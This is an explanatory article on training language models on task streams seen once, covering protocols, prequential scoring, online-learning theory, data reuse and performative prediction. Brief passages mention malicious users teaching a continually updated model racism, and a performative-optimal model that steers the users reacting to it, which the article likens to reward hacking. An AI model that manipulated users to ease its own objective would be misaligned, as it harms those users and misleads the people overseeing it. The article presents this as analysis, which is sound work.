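# Training Language Models on a Stream Seen Once, and What It Shows About Deployed Systems That Improve Themselves

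## What it means to see each example once

In single-pass streaming training, a language model attempts tasks one after another, receives a score or some other reaction to each, adjusts itself and moves on without returning. Researchers use this method to imitate a system that keeps learning after its release. Most chatbots and coding assistants do not learn this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic introduction to the subject, explains that a developer usually trains the model in large blocks before release and then freezes it, so praising a chatbot for a good answer changes nothing inside it. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, the software is looking up notes stored separately from the model.

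A model that learns from use might get better at its job, learn unwanted behavior or lose abilities. Few such systems are open to study, so researchers experiment with models trained on streams of tasks instead. How well these experiments represent deployed systems depends partly on what "once" means, and researchers use the word in several different ways.

### The parts of a training run

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Training changes the weights. In a gradient update, software computes how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of error on some examples, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

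Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and the error is large when the model gives the answer's tokens a low probability. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and multi-epoch fine-tuning makes several passes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that with one example per update, the number of updates equals the number of epochs times the number of unique examples. So 2,000 updates can come from 2,000 examples seen once or from 200 examples seen ten times.

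Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes an attempt, called a rollout, and receives an outcome signal such as a test result, a grader's score, an error message or a user's reaction. The update then makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less so. This requires a standard for what counts as good on each task, since a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one.

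GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, gets its standard by posing the same task several times. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*, the number that decides whether the update reinforces or suppresses it:

advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

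Suppose four attempts at a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. A group of one always has this problem, because a single attempt is its own average. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training agents while they are in use, excludes GRPO for this reason. Other methods don't need a group. For example, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) takes one response per prompt and normalizes advantages across a batch of different prompts.

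SDPO, a form of self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher's token-by-token predictions are those the model makes when it is also given feedback on its attempt, or a successful attempt at the same task. Training moves the predictions the model makes without that information toward the ones it makes with it. A single failed attempt with an informative error message is enough to produce an update. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compare SDPO with GRPO in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. For both methods, they train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the original weights fixed, so the operator can restore the old model by removing the adapter. At the rank they use, 32, an adapter for a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 262,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million weights in the matrix itself.

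### The loop, and three counts inside it

In its plainest form the protocol is a loop:

1. A task arrives.
2. The model attempts it with its current weights.
3. The environment returns an outcome signal, and the researchers record a score.
4. A gradient update changes the weights.
5. The next task arrives, and the model with the new weights attempts it.

Definitions vary in strictness. *AgentStream* (2026), a framework for testing agents that accumulate experience, reveals each task only after the agent has finished the previous one, and supplies no correct answers. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) also gives the model no early access to the evaluation data, which excludes methods that train on a test question before answering it and methods that need the whole test set at the start. Streaming reinforcement learning, as *Active perception and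 disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) defines it, is stricter still, because the learner must process each piece of data immediately and then discard it. Most online reinforcement learning is less strict and keeps a replay buffer, a store of past attempts that training can sample from again.

These differences reflect three quantities that the word "once" does not distinguish. The first is the number of visits to a task, meaning how often the task comes up during training. The second is the number of attempts the model makes on each visit. The third is the number of gradient uses, meaning how many updates use each attempt.

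Training on 100 tasks for three epochs, with 16 attempts per task in each epoch, requires 100 × 3 × 16 = 4,800 attempts. A strict single pass, with one visit and one attempt per task, requires 100. The total number of attempts is the interaction budget, which is 48 times larger in the first case. Gradient uses do not count toward it, because training again on a stored attempt takes computing time but no further interaction with the environment or the user.

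In both stream studies named earlier, each task comes up once in training, but the studies differ widely on the other counts. The table applies their settings to the same 100 tasks. The totals for Mirtaheri and colleagues are scaled up because their streams were shorter.

| Design | Visits per task | Attempts per visit | Gradient uses per attempt | Attempts for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict single pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
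| Fallah and colleagues | 1 | 1 | several; an attempt stays available for up to 25 or 50 updates | 100 |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO | 1 | 32 | 4 | 3,200 |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, SDPO | 1 | 48 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Three epochs, 16 attempts each | 3 | 16 | 1 | 4,800 |

The SDPO design visits each task once but has exactly the same interaction budget as the three-epoch design. It makes its 48 attempts in three consecutive rounds of 16, with an update after each round, whereas multi-epoch training would spread those rounds across the whole run. Fallah and colleagues strictly limit attempts but allow many gradient uses of each attempt. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, which revisits tasks without reusing old attempts. It stores promising tasks without the model's responses and has the model attempt them afresh later in training.

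Stored attempts become less suitable for gradient updates as the model changes. An attempt is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it, and each update moves a stored attempt further off-policy. Training software commonly corrects for this with the ratio of the probability of the attempt's tokens under the current weights to their probability under the weights that produced them. It clips the ratio to keep an old attempt from changing the model too much. The correction works less well as the two versions of the model diverge.

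When attempts are scarce, a developer in a laboratory can also choose which prompts to use them on. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes making a few pilot attempts on each prompt and using the rest of a fixed budget on prompts where the rewards vary, since a group-based method can learn only from those. The developer of a deployed model can't choose prompts this way, because users decide what to ask.

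### Scoring each task before learning from it

Score-then-update evaluation is the usual way to evaluate a learner that never returns to a task. It scores the learner on each task before training on it. Statisticians call the idea prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Mirtaheri and colleagues trace it to a 1984 paper by A. P. Dawid and to 2013 work by João Gama and two co-authors on evaluating algorithms that learn from data streams.

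If *p*ⱼ is the share of successful attempts on task *j* before the model has learned anything from that task, the score for a stream of *N* tasks is the average

*S* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

and the benefit of learning is the difference between *S* and the score of the same model with learning switched off. The method needs no separate test set, and a model cannot raise its score by memorizing a task it has already met. It also charges for slowness. A learner that reaches 70% only at the end of the stream scores lower than one that gets there halfway.

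Seeing each example only once makes the measured success rate noisy. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the model makes one attempt on each of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% success and 100 tasks that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs roughly from 40% to 60%. Halving the error takes 400 tasks. Detecting improvement within a single stream is harder because it requires comparing one part of the stream with another. The success rate on the first 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, as does the rate on the last 50, and the difference between them has an error of about 10. A model whose success rate rose from 45% to 55% would often appear not to have improved.

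More attempts per task reduce the noise from individual attempts, but not the noise from which tasks happened to be in the stream. Suppose 22 tasks are drawn from a large pool, and the model always solves half the tasks in the pool and never solves the others. Sixteen attempts at each task would then give no more information than one, and the error in estimating performance on the pool would stay near 11 points. If the model instead had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, 16 attempts would bring the error below 3 points. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these cases. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare methods on the same tasks, which removes much of this noise, and run the stream in several orders, which shows how much a result depends on which tasks came early.

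An average taken while the model is changing also doesn't measure any single version of it. It combines the untrained model's results on the first task with the much-altered model's results on the last, and it doesn't show whether the final model could still do the early tasks. To find that out, researchers have to break the protocol and return to earlier tasks. Fallah and colleagues, for example, save a copy of the model after every 20 scenarios and test each copy on all 100.

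### Why a stream resembles deployment

The main argument for the protocol is that actions in the world are hard to undo. Fallah and colleagues write that an agent's actions and their effects "can only be sampled once per scenario", because real environments do not reset. An agent that has sent an email or placed an order cannot try fifteen other versions and keep the best. Engineers can build a simulated copy of the environment, but Fallah and colleagues expect copies with enough scale and realism to become prohibitively expensive as environments grow more complex.

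In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show on AI, argues that current training methods make fast progress only in fields that are "grindable" as well as checkable. A field is grindable if developers can run many parallel attempts against an identical, replayable copy of the task. Code qualifies because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a repository. Checkout on a live shopping site does not, because the site would detect and block the thousand agents, even though it is easy to tell whether an order went through. Court cases, elections and new businesses are even harder to grind because their results take months or years and the same conditions never recur.

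Users impose a similar limit. Few people would answer the same follow-up question 16 times so that the software could compute a group average, and someone who has read the first answer can't respond to the next as if they hadn't. Each task is also new when it arrives, so the system can't practise on it beforehand, though it may resemble earlier tasks, as successive bugs in one code repository do. A laboratory can discard the poor early attempts of a training run, but a deployed system's early attempts go to customers. Score-then-update evaluation reflects this by including early failures in the total.

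### Where the imitation is loose

The outcome signal in these experiments is far cleaner than what users provide. Fallah and colleagues score each response with a short program that checks it against a list of rules, and Mirtaheri and colleagues use the graders that came with their benchmarks. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, point out that real interactions rarely return a numerical reward. They return text instead, such as a description of what happened, an error or a change of state. Human reactions are even harder to interpret, since a user who stops replying may have what they wanted or may have given up. Program graders also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time. In one database task used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the grader rejected correct counts over row order, which the instructions had not specified.

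The streams in these studies are short. Mirtaheri and colleagues use 21 to 44 tasks per stream, and Fallah and colleagues use 100 scenarios. A popular product receives that many requests almost at once. Damage that builds up slowly over thousands of updates could easily go unseen in a stream this short, so finding no harm in such a study is weak evidence that a year of operation would be harmless.

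Some of the experiments also rely on resets, which are supposed to be unavailable. They run sixteen benchmark attempts in parallel, each in a fresh session of the same environment, which would be mostly impossible with a customer's live database.

Companies have no reason to discard their data after one use. They can keep logs, filter them, train on them in batches for as many epochs as they like, and test the result before release. In each round, the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues gathers records of interactions during deployment, extracts lessons from them, trains those lessons into the weights, and redeploys the improved model to gather more. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains on its users' reactions in repeated cycles. A large operator also sees the same kind of request from many different people, which partly makes up for being unable to repeat an attempt with any one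 of them. Deployment therefore tightly limits how many times a model can attempt each task, but hardly limits how many times it can train on the resulting data. In this respect, a design with one attempt and a replay buffer is closer to commercial practice than one that makes dozens of attempts at a task and then discards them, even though both visit each task only once.

### Whether deployed models need new weights

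All of this assumes that a model must change its weights to learn on the job, which is disputed. The alternative is in-context learning, in which the model adapts through text in its prompt. A frozen-weight agent works this way, keeping its experience in notes, memory files or tools.

Patel argues for weight updates because only deployment reveals what organizations want from a model and which mistakes it makes in real work, and laboratories throw this information away. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, none of which now improves the model. He also does not think ever-longer contexts can replace training. A model refers back to its context through stored intermediate results, which grow with everything it has read, and he considers this unworkable across many users. Human learning, he argues, involves a compression that helps people generalize.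 In an earlier essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he illustrated the problem with a saxophone lesson in which a student tries once, fails and leaves, and the next student has to play from written notes about what went wrong. Mowshowitz replied that memory features and LoRA adapters could handle the kind of preference learning Patel was missing, though they allow no radical change.

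Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and thought that together with ordinary training it "may just be enough" for the very powerful systems he expects. In programming, he said, a model reads a codebase into its context and picks up in minutes what a new employee takes months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because its memory is already written down. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, however, and he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

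How much experience fits into a context depends on the form it takes. In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, Epoch AI calculates that a screen recording at two frames per second and 250 tokens per frame uses 500 tokens a second, so a context of one million tokens holds about half an hour of work, and eight months would take ten billion. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks about 100,000 tokens in a working day, so a million tokens last ten days and a year needs about 35 million. Amodei's claim that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning is therefore reasonable for a job that consists of text, but much too optimistic for one that has to be watched. Epoch AI also cautions that models can lose track of what they are doing well before their context is full, and that very long contexts are expensive to serve.

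Others doubt that the question matters much for the impact of AI. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating on a day's worth of data tends either to erase older abilities or to achieve very little. There is also a safety argument for keeping the weights fixed. Transformer notes that if a model changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training over time. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, also on LessWrong, suggests that weight-based learning is nearer than most people assume, and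 warns that it would disrupt technical safety research that assumes frozen weights.

Experiments so far do not clearly support either side. Fallah and colleagues found weight updates far better than in-context learning at resisting an adversary, while Mirtaheri and colleagues got their largest single gain from context in tasks such as repairing code and querying databases. In the broadest comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran eight methods through the same sequences of stages. One method that rewrites only the prompt gained almost 40% on financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Self-distillation retained what it had learned but was slow to replace outdated facts. GRPO was best at replacing them, provided the reward was reliable. They conclude that the right kind of update depends on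 how the world is changing. Their methods learned from prepared training data, which users do not supply.

The two camps also overlap, because changing the weights can be a way of using the context better. Bansal et al. (2026), in *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, make small gradient updates on the text the model has been asked to read, and report average gains of 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. But those gains are for a four-billion-parameter model, and the three comparisons above used models of eight or nine billion. Amodei's argument depends on how well the largest models use very long contexts, which none of these experiments measured.

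## Theory: what one pass over the data can and cannot learn

Most of the mathematics of learning from a stream is older than language models, and much of it relies on the fact that a model's weights cannot depend on an example before the model has trained on it. Theorists have worked out what this independence guarantees, when a learner does better by reusing old examples even though this gives up the independence, and what goes wrong when the model influences the data it will learn from next.

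### Why a fresh example is special

Let *f*(*w*; *z*) be the loss of a model with weights *w* on an example *z*. Let *F*(*w*) be the expected loss, the average of *f* over all the examples the model might meet, weighted by how often they occur. Developers want *F* to be low but cannot compute it, because it includes examples that nobody has collected. If *z* is a new random draw, independent of *w*, then

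E[∇*f*(*w*; *z*)] = ∇*F*(*w*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and E for the average over possible draws of *z*. The gradient from one fresh example is noisy, but it has no systematic error, so statisticians call it an unbiased estimate. A learner that takes small steps along such gradients reduces the true expected loss without ever computing it.

A second visit to the same example lacks this property. Suppose a learner is estimating an average whose true value is 0, and its loss is half the squared distance between its estimate and the example. The estimate starts at 0 and the first example is 1, so a step size of 0.5 moves the estimate to 0.5. A fresh example would then move it back to 0.25 on average, but repeating the first example would move it to 0.75, because the estimate already contains that example's error.

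Repeating a whole dataset does less harm than this because the errors of different examples partly cancel. Training then approaches the minimum of the average loss on the sample, called the empirical loss, instead of the minimum of *F*. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the sample average typically differs from the true average by about 0.1, and further passes cannot remove that error. Bottou and Le Cun (2003), in *Large Scale Online Learning*, therefore argue that suitably designed methods that process one example at a time perform best in the long run when data is abundant and computing power is scarce.

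Independence also justifies score-then-update evaluation. The loss on a fresh example is an unbiased estimate of the model's current expected loss if it is measured before the update, but it is too low if measured afterward. In the example above, the updated estimate of 0.5 has a loss of 0.125 on the example used to update it but, if the noise variance is 1, an expected loss of 0.625 on new ones.

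### Regret and the guarantee for a single pass

Online learning theory judges a stream learner by its regret. In each round *t* the learner commits to weights *w*ₜ, incurs a loss ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) and receives some feedback. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) defines regret against any fixed weights *u* as

Regret = [ℓ₁(*w*₁) + … + ℓ_T(*w*_T)] − [ℓ₁(*u*) + … + ℓ_T(*u*)]

The first sum is the total that score-then-update evaluation records, but with losses instead of successes. The second is the total loss the learner would have had if it had used *u* from the start. The definition applies however the tasks are chosen, even if an adversary chooses them.

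If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), gradient descent keeps regret low. Let *G* be the largest possible length of a gradient, *D* the distance from the starting weights to *u*, and η the step size. Each update then satisfies

new squared distance to *u* ≤ old squared distance − 2η[ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − ℓₜ(*u*)] + η²*G*²

So when the learner does much worse than *u* in a round, its update moves it closer to *u*. Summing the inequalities over all *T* rounds cancels the intermediate distances and bounds the regret by *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2. The best step size, η = *D*/(*G*√*T*), makes this bound *DG*√*T*.

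Online-to-batch conversion turns the result into a statement about future performance. It requires each example to be an independent draw from the same distribution. The loss in round *t* then equals *F*(*w*ₜ) on average, because *w*ₜ depends only on earlier examples. Convexity ensures that the average of all the weights along the way does at least as well as the average round. Dividing the regret by *T* gives

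expected excess loss ≤ *DG*/√*T*

where the excess is measured against the best fixed weights. If *D* = *G* = 1, 100 examples give a bound of 0.1 and 10,000 give 0.01. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, obtains the convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, in the same way. SGD is the method of updating on one randomly drawn example, or a few, at a time. An early version of the conversion comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, who proved risk bounds for arbitrary online methods in classification and regression.

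These bounds hold on average over many possible streams, but a deployed model gets only one. For losses between 0 and 1, *Online Learning* adds a term to account for luck, so that the bound holds for a single stream with a chosen probability. At 95% probability, the term is 2√(2 ln 40 / *T*), which is 0.054 for 10,000 examples and 0.54 for 100. The theory therefore guarantees almost nothing about a stream of 100 tasks, the longest in the two simulated deployments described earlier, although actual results may be much better than this worst-case bound.

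Low regret isn't guaranteed either, even if an operator completely refits the model to all past data before each round. The textbook gives an example with a single weight *w* between −1 and 1. The loss is −0.5*w* in the first round and then alternates between *w* and −*w*. After the first round, the best fit to past data is always the wrong extreme, so refitting gives a loss of 1 every round, while a constant weight of 0 gives a loss of 0.

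### When several passes help

Bottou and Le Cun argue for a single pass because it saves computing time. They show that, close to the optimum, one well-designed pass over *t* examples is as accurate as the best possible fit to those examples, and both have a squared error that shrinks as 1/*t*. A fast batch method needs about log log *N* passes over *N* examples to reach that accuracy, so the one-pass method can process more examples in the same time. In an experiment with 20 inputs and up to a million synthetic examples, the two methods had nearly the same test error for the same amount of data, and the single pass took less time.

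The proof assumes an unlimited supply of independent examples and an expected loss that is convex with a single minimum in the region concerned. It also assumes that the updates are scaled by a matrix that approaches the inverse of the loss's second derivatives. For a model with billions of weights, that matrix would have billions of rows, but Bottou and Le Cun note that cruder versions keep the 1/*t* rate with a worse constant. The assumption of unlimited examples is a larger problem for a deployed model, which, as described earlier, has enough computing power to train on its attempts but too few attempts.

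With limited data, extra passes provably help on some problems. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) shows this for least-squares regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features. A problem's difficulty depends on α, which measures how quickly the variance of the features falls off from one direction to the next, and *r*, which is small when the best predictor depends heavily on directions with little variance. One pass is optimal if *r* ≥ (α − 1)/(2α). On harder problems, the data runs out before the weights have moved far enough, because gradients in the low-variance directions are tiny and a larger step size would make training unstable.

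On these hard problems, the error after one pass over *n* examples shrinks as *n* to the power −2*r*. With more passes, under further conditions on the features, it shrinks as *n* to the power −2*r*α/(2*r*α + 1). If α = 4 and *r* = 1/4, then ignoring constants, one pass over 1,000 examples gives an error of about 0.03 and ten passes give 0.01. With a million examples, one pass gives 0.001 and 100 passes give 0.0001. The useful number of passes grows with the dataset, as the title of *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a later analysis of linear regression, also indicates. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) shows that a small fixed number of passes, *k*, over *N* examples can match one pass over *kN* fresh ones. All these results assume independent examples from a fixed distribution.

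In *SGD*, Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) study a much broader class of problems, in which only the expected loss must be convex and the loss on any single example may have any shape. One pass achieves an error of order 1/√*n* on all of them. They construct a problem on which one pass can do no better, whatever the step size, while *k* passes achieve 1/√(*nk*), as if there were *k* times as much data. In this artificial construction, each example consists of *k* independent parts, and a control variable that grows during training exposes a different part on each pass, so the learner effectively sees new data each time.

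Their algorithm also trains on only half the examples and uses the other half to choose which pass to stop after, so it never does much worse than a single pass. Without such a check, repeating the data can prevent learning. On the same problem, a learner that minimizes the training loss learns nothing, because there are so many input variables that some match the training data by chance, and the learner relies on those.

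*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies networks closer to the models in use today. These networks have one hidden layer, and the target depends on only a few directions in the space of *d* random input variables. One target is the cubic *x*³ − 3*x*, where *x* is the input along one hidden direction. This cubic has zero linear correlation with *x*, so a learner that uses a fresh batch at each step cannot find the direction in any fixed number of steps. Learning from one example at a time would take on the order of *d*² examples. But two steps on the same batch of size proportional to *d* are enough to begin finding the direction. The simulations used *d* = 5,000 and a batch of 15,000 examples.

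Reuse works here because, after the first step, the weights depend on the batch's labels. This dependence biases the gradient, but it also makes the second step respond to a transformed version of each label, and the transformed label does correlate with the hidden direction. Symmetric targets still cannot be learned in a fixed number of steps, with or without reuse. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, very high dimension and a fixed output layer. It covers learning a new feature, whereas fine-tuning may mostly need features that the model already has.

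### A target that moves

All the results on repeated passes assume that old examples describe the same world as new ones. A simple tracking problem shows what changes when they do not. The learner estimates an average that drifts. Each observation equals the current average plus noise of variance *r* (unrelated to the *r* above), and the average then moves by a random amount of variance *q*. The learner moves its estimate a fraction *s* of the way toward each observation. If *V* is the long-run average squared error when the next observation arrives, then

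*V* = (1 − *s*)²*V* + *s*²*r* + *q*, and therefore *V* = (*s*²*r* + *q*)/(2*s* − *s*²)

The table gives the result for *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.01, split into error from noise and error from lagging behind the target. The last column shows how many recent observations carry about 90% of the weight in the estimate.

| Step size *s* | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total | Observations with 90% of the weight |
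|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 | 3 to 4 |

The best step size is about 0.095. A smaller one gives too much weight to outdated observations, and a larger one gives too much weight to noise. Even the best learner's error levels off at about 0.105 instead of falling to zero, however long the stream runs.

Old data can greatly increase error in this problem. A learner that gives equal weight to the last 1,000 observations has an average squared error of about 3.3, compared with 1.01 for a learner that uses only the latest observation. Equal weighting works best over about the last 17 observations. Training for many epochs on a complete log of past interactions resembles averaging over 1,000 observations, since each pass strengthens the influence of outdated examples. If *q* is zero, the average over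 1,000 has an error of only 0.001, and it is right to keep all the data.

A language model must track many things that change at different speeds. Grammar hardly changes, while a software library's interface may change overnight. No single step size or replay buffer suits both. Low regret also means less when the world changes, because regret compares the learner with the best fixed weights, which may perform poorly throughout.

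### Learning only from the response given

In the tracking problem, the learner sees every observation regardless of its estimate. Supervised fine-tuning is similar, because we can compute the loss on a demonstration for any set of weights. *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm* (2013) calls this the full information setting, in which the learner gets the whole loss function after each decision. But a deployed assistant learns only how the user reacted to the response it gave. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns a slot machine's payout only by playing it.

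A system that gets feedback only on the responses it gives (bandit feedback) can settle permanently on a worse response. Suppose response A satisfies 60% of users and response B satisfies 50%. The system tries each once, then always uses the one with the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails its only trial and B succeeds. A's observed rate then stays at zero and B's stays above zero, so the system never tries A again. However much more data it collects, it will satisfy 50% of users on average instead of 60%.

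The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes giving a response that currently looks worse. If the system chooses between A and B at random on 5% of tasks, it tries each often enough to discover that A is better, and afterwards uses B on only 2.5% of tasks. Language models already explore somewhat because they usually sample their responses at random, but they will almost never try a response to which they assign almost no probability.

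Weighting can restore an unbiased estimate of each response's reward. If the system chose a response with probability *p*, it divides the reward by *p*, and it counts zero for responses it did not choose. The average is then *p* × (reward/*p*), which equals the reward. The estimate is noisy when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.01, a reward of 1 counts as 100, so a rarely used response needs many trials before its estimate is reliable.

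### When the model changes the data

A deployed model can also change which tasks arrive and how they turn out. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and thereby makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it causes itself:

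PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same weights.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upward at a rate of at least γ. It must also be smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most β as the weights or the data change. Finally, the data must depend only weakly on the model. A change of size *x* in the weights may shift the distribution by at most ε*x*, with ε < γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

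Retraining can fail to converge if any of the three conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable point exists. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining may still converge in a particular case without all three conditions, but this is not guaranteed.

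*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem where retraining converges to the worst possible model. In one version, the weight θ lies between −1 and 1, deployment causes the data *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, with lower values better. Here γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, so retraining is guaranteed to converge. Starting from θ = 1, the data is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The best weight for that data is 0.75, which would have scored −0.28 on it. But releasing the model with that weight changes the data to 0.56, and the actual loss is −0.14. Each later round also lowers the loss on the logged data but raises it after release. The loss is −0.08 after the next round, and the process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest value possible.

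Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data responds weakly enough to the deployed model, but in this example their bound on the distance is larger than the whole range of possible weights. Miller and colleagues conclude that training has to account for the model's own effect on the data. They propose estimating that effect first and then optimizing against the estimate, which requires deploying different models and comparing the resulting data.

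The optimal model, however, can be miscalibrated. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a biased coin whose bias shifts toward the prediction. With μ = ε = 0.2 in their notation, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Its squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Optimizing the performative risk can therefore mean steering the users who react to a system, which comes close to reward hacking.

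Whether a learner approaches a stable point or an optimal one depends on how its gradient is taken. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explains that a gradient taken inside the expectation treats the data as given and leads to stable points, while one taken outside it includes the model's effect on the data and leads toward optimal points. Ordinary fine-tuning on logs uses the first kind of gradient. Reinforcement learning includes a response's effects within the rewarded interaction, but usually not its effects on who comes back next month or what they ask.

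### Which results apply to large networks

The arguments that gradients and first-visit scores are unbiased both apply to networks of any size. The gradient argument requires only that the loss has a gradient and that the example is independent of the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average recorded loss stays close to the average true loss of the successive models, with the same kind of allowance for chance as before and no assumption of convexity. Both arguments require independent examples, but the examples in a real stream are often related. Ten consecutive requests from one programmer about one repository, for instance, provide less information than ten independent requests.

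The bound *DG*/√*T* does not apply to neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights. Kale and colleagues show that a weaker condition gives a similar rate, and they describe a small two-layer network that meets it. But they say it would be "a stretch" to claim that practical networks resemble their constructions. The usual optimizers also depart from the theory. *Online Learning* mentions that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each step using past gradients, fails on particular sequences of losses. The bound may still offer a rough intuition for why fine-tuning can work with few examples, since a pretrained model starts close to good weights and *D* is therefore small.

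The theorems on repeated passes show that reusing data can help, but a developer can't use them to decide how many epochs to give a language model. They depend on quantities such as α and *r*, which are known in synthetic problems but have no agreed counterpart in a conversation, so the developer has to find the number of epochs by experiment. A language model faces the same kind of trade-off between noise and lag as the tracking problem, but the best step size for that problem doesn't transfer to it.

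The convergence guarantee for performative prediction does not hold for large networks because it requires a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has only one minimum, but swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing the function. LoRA adapters have the same problem, since each is a product of two matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depends on the model's predictions instead of its weights, which suits networks better. Sample size is also an obstacle, because in Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample version of the theorem, the number of examples needed per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is very high for text.

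The theory's warnings carry over to larger models better than its guarantees do. The bad habit with two responses and the retraining loop that converges to the worst model can both occur in systems described by only one or two numbers, and a larger model does not remove their causes. An operator can look for both problems by keeping some exploration in the system and comparing each release with the previous one on live users as well as logs.

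## Experiments that vary how often data is reused

To measure how useful repetition is, researchers train similar models with different amounts of it and compare the results. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning experiments, every pass contains the same tokens. Training from a replay buffer repeats whole attempts, while posing a task again repeats only the prompt.

### Repeated text in pretraining

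Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In the late 2010s it usually took many epochs. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) lists 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, another early language model, and argues that developers should collect more text and use it once. In one experiment, Komatsuzaki trained a model with 45 million weights for 65,000 updates, going through either 45 million tokens ten times or 450 million tokens once. The single-pass run matched the best loss of the ten-epoch run after 20,000 updates, a speedup of 3.3 times. For a model with 18 million weights, the speedup was 1.9 times. The single-pass models did not overfit, meaning their loss on new text did not start rising as training continued.

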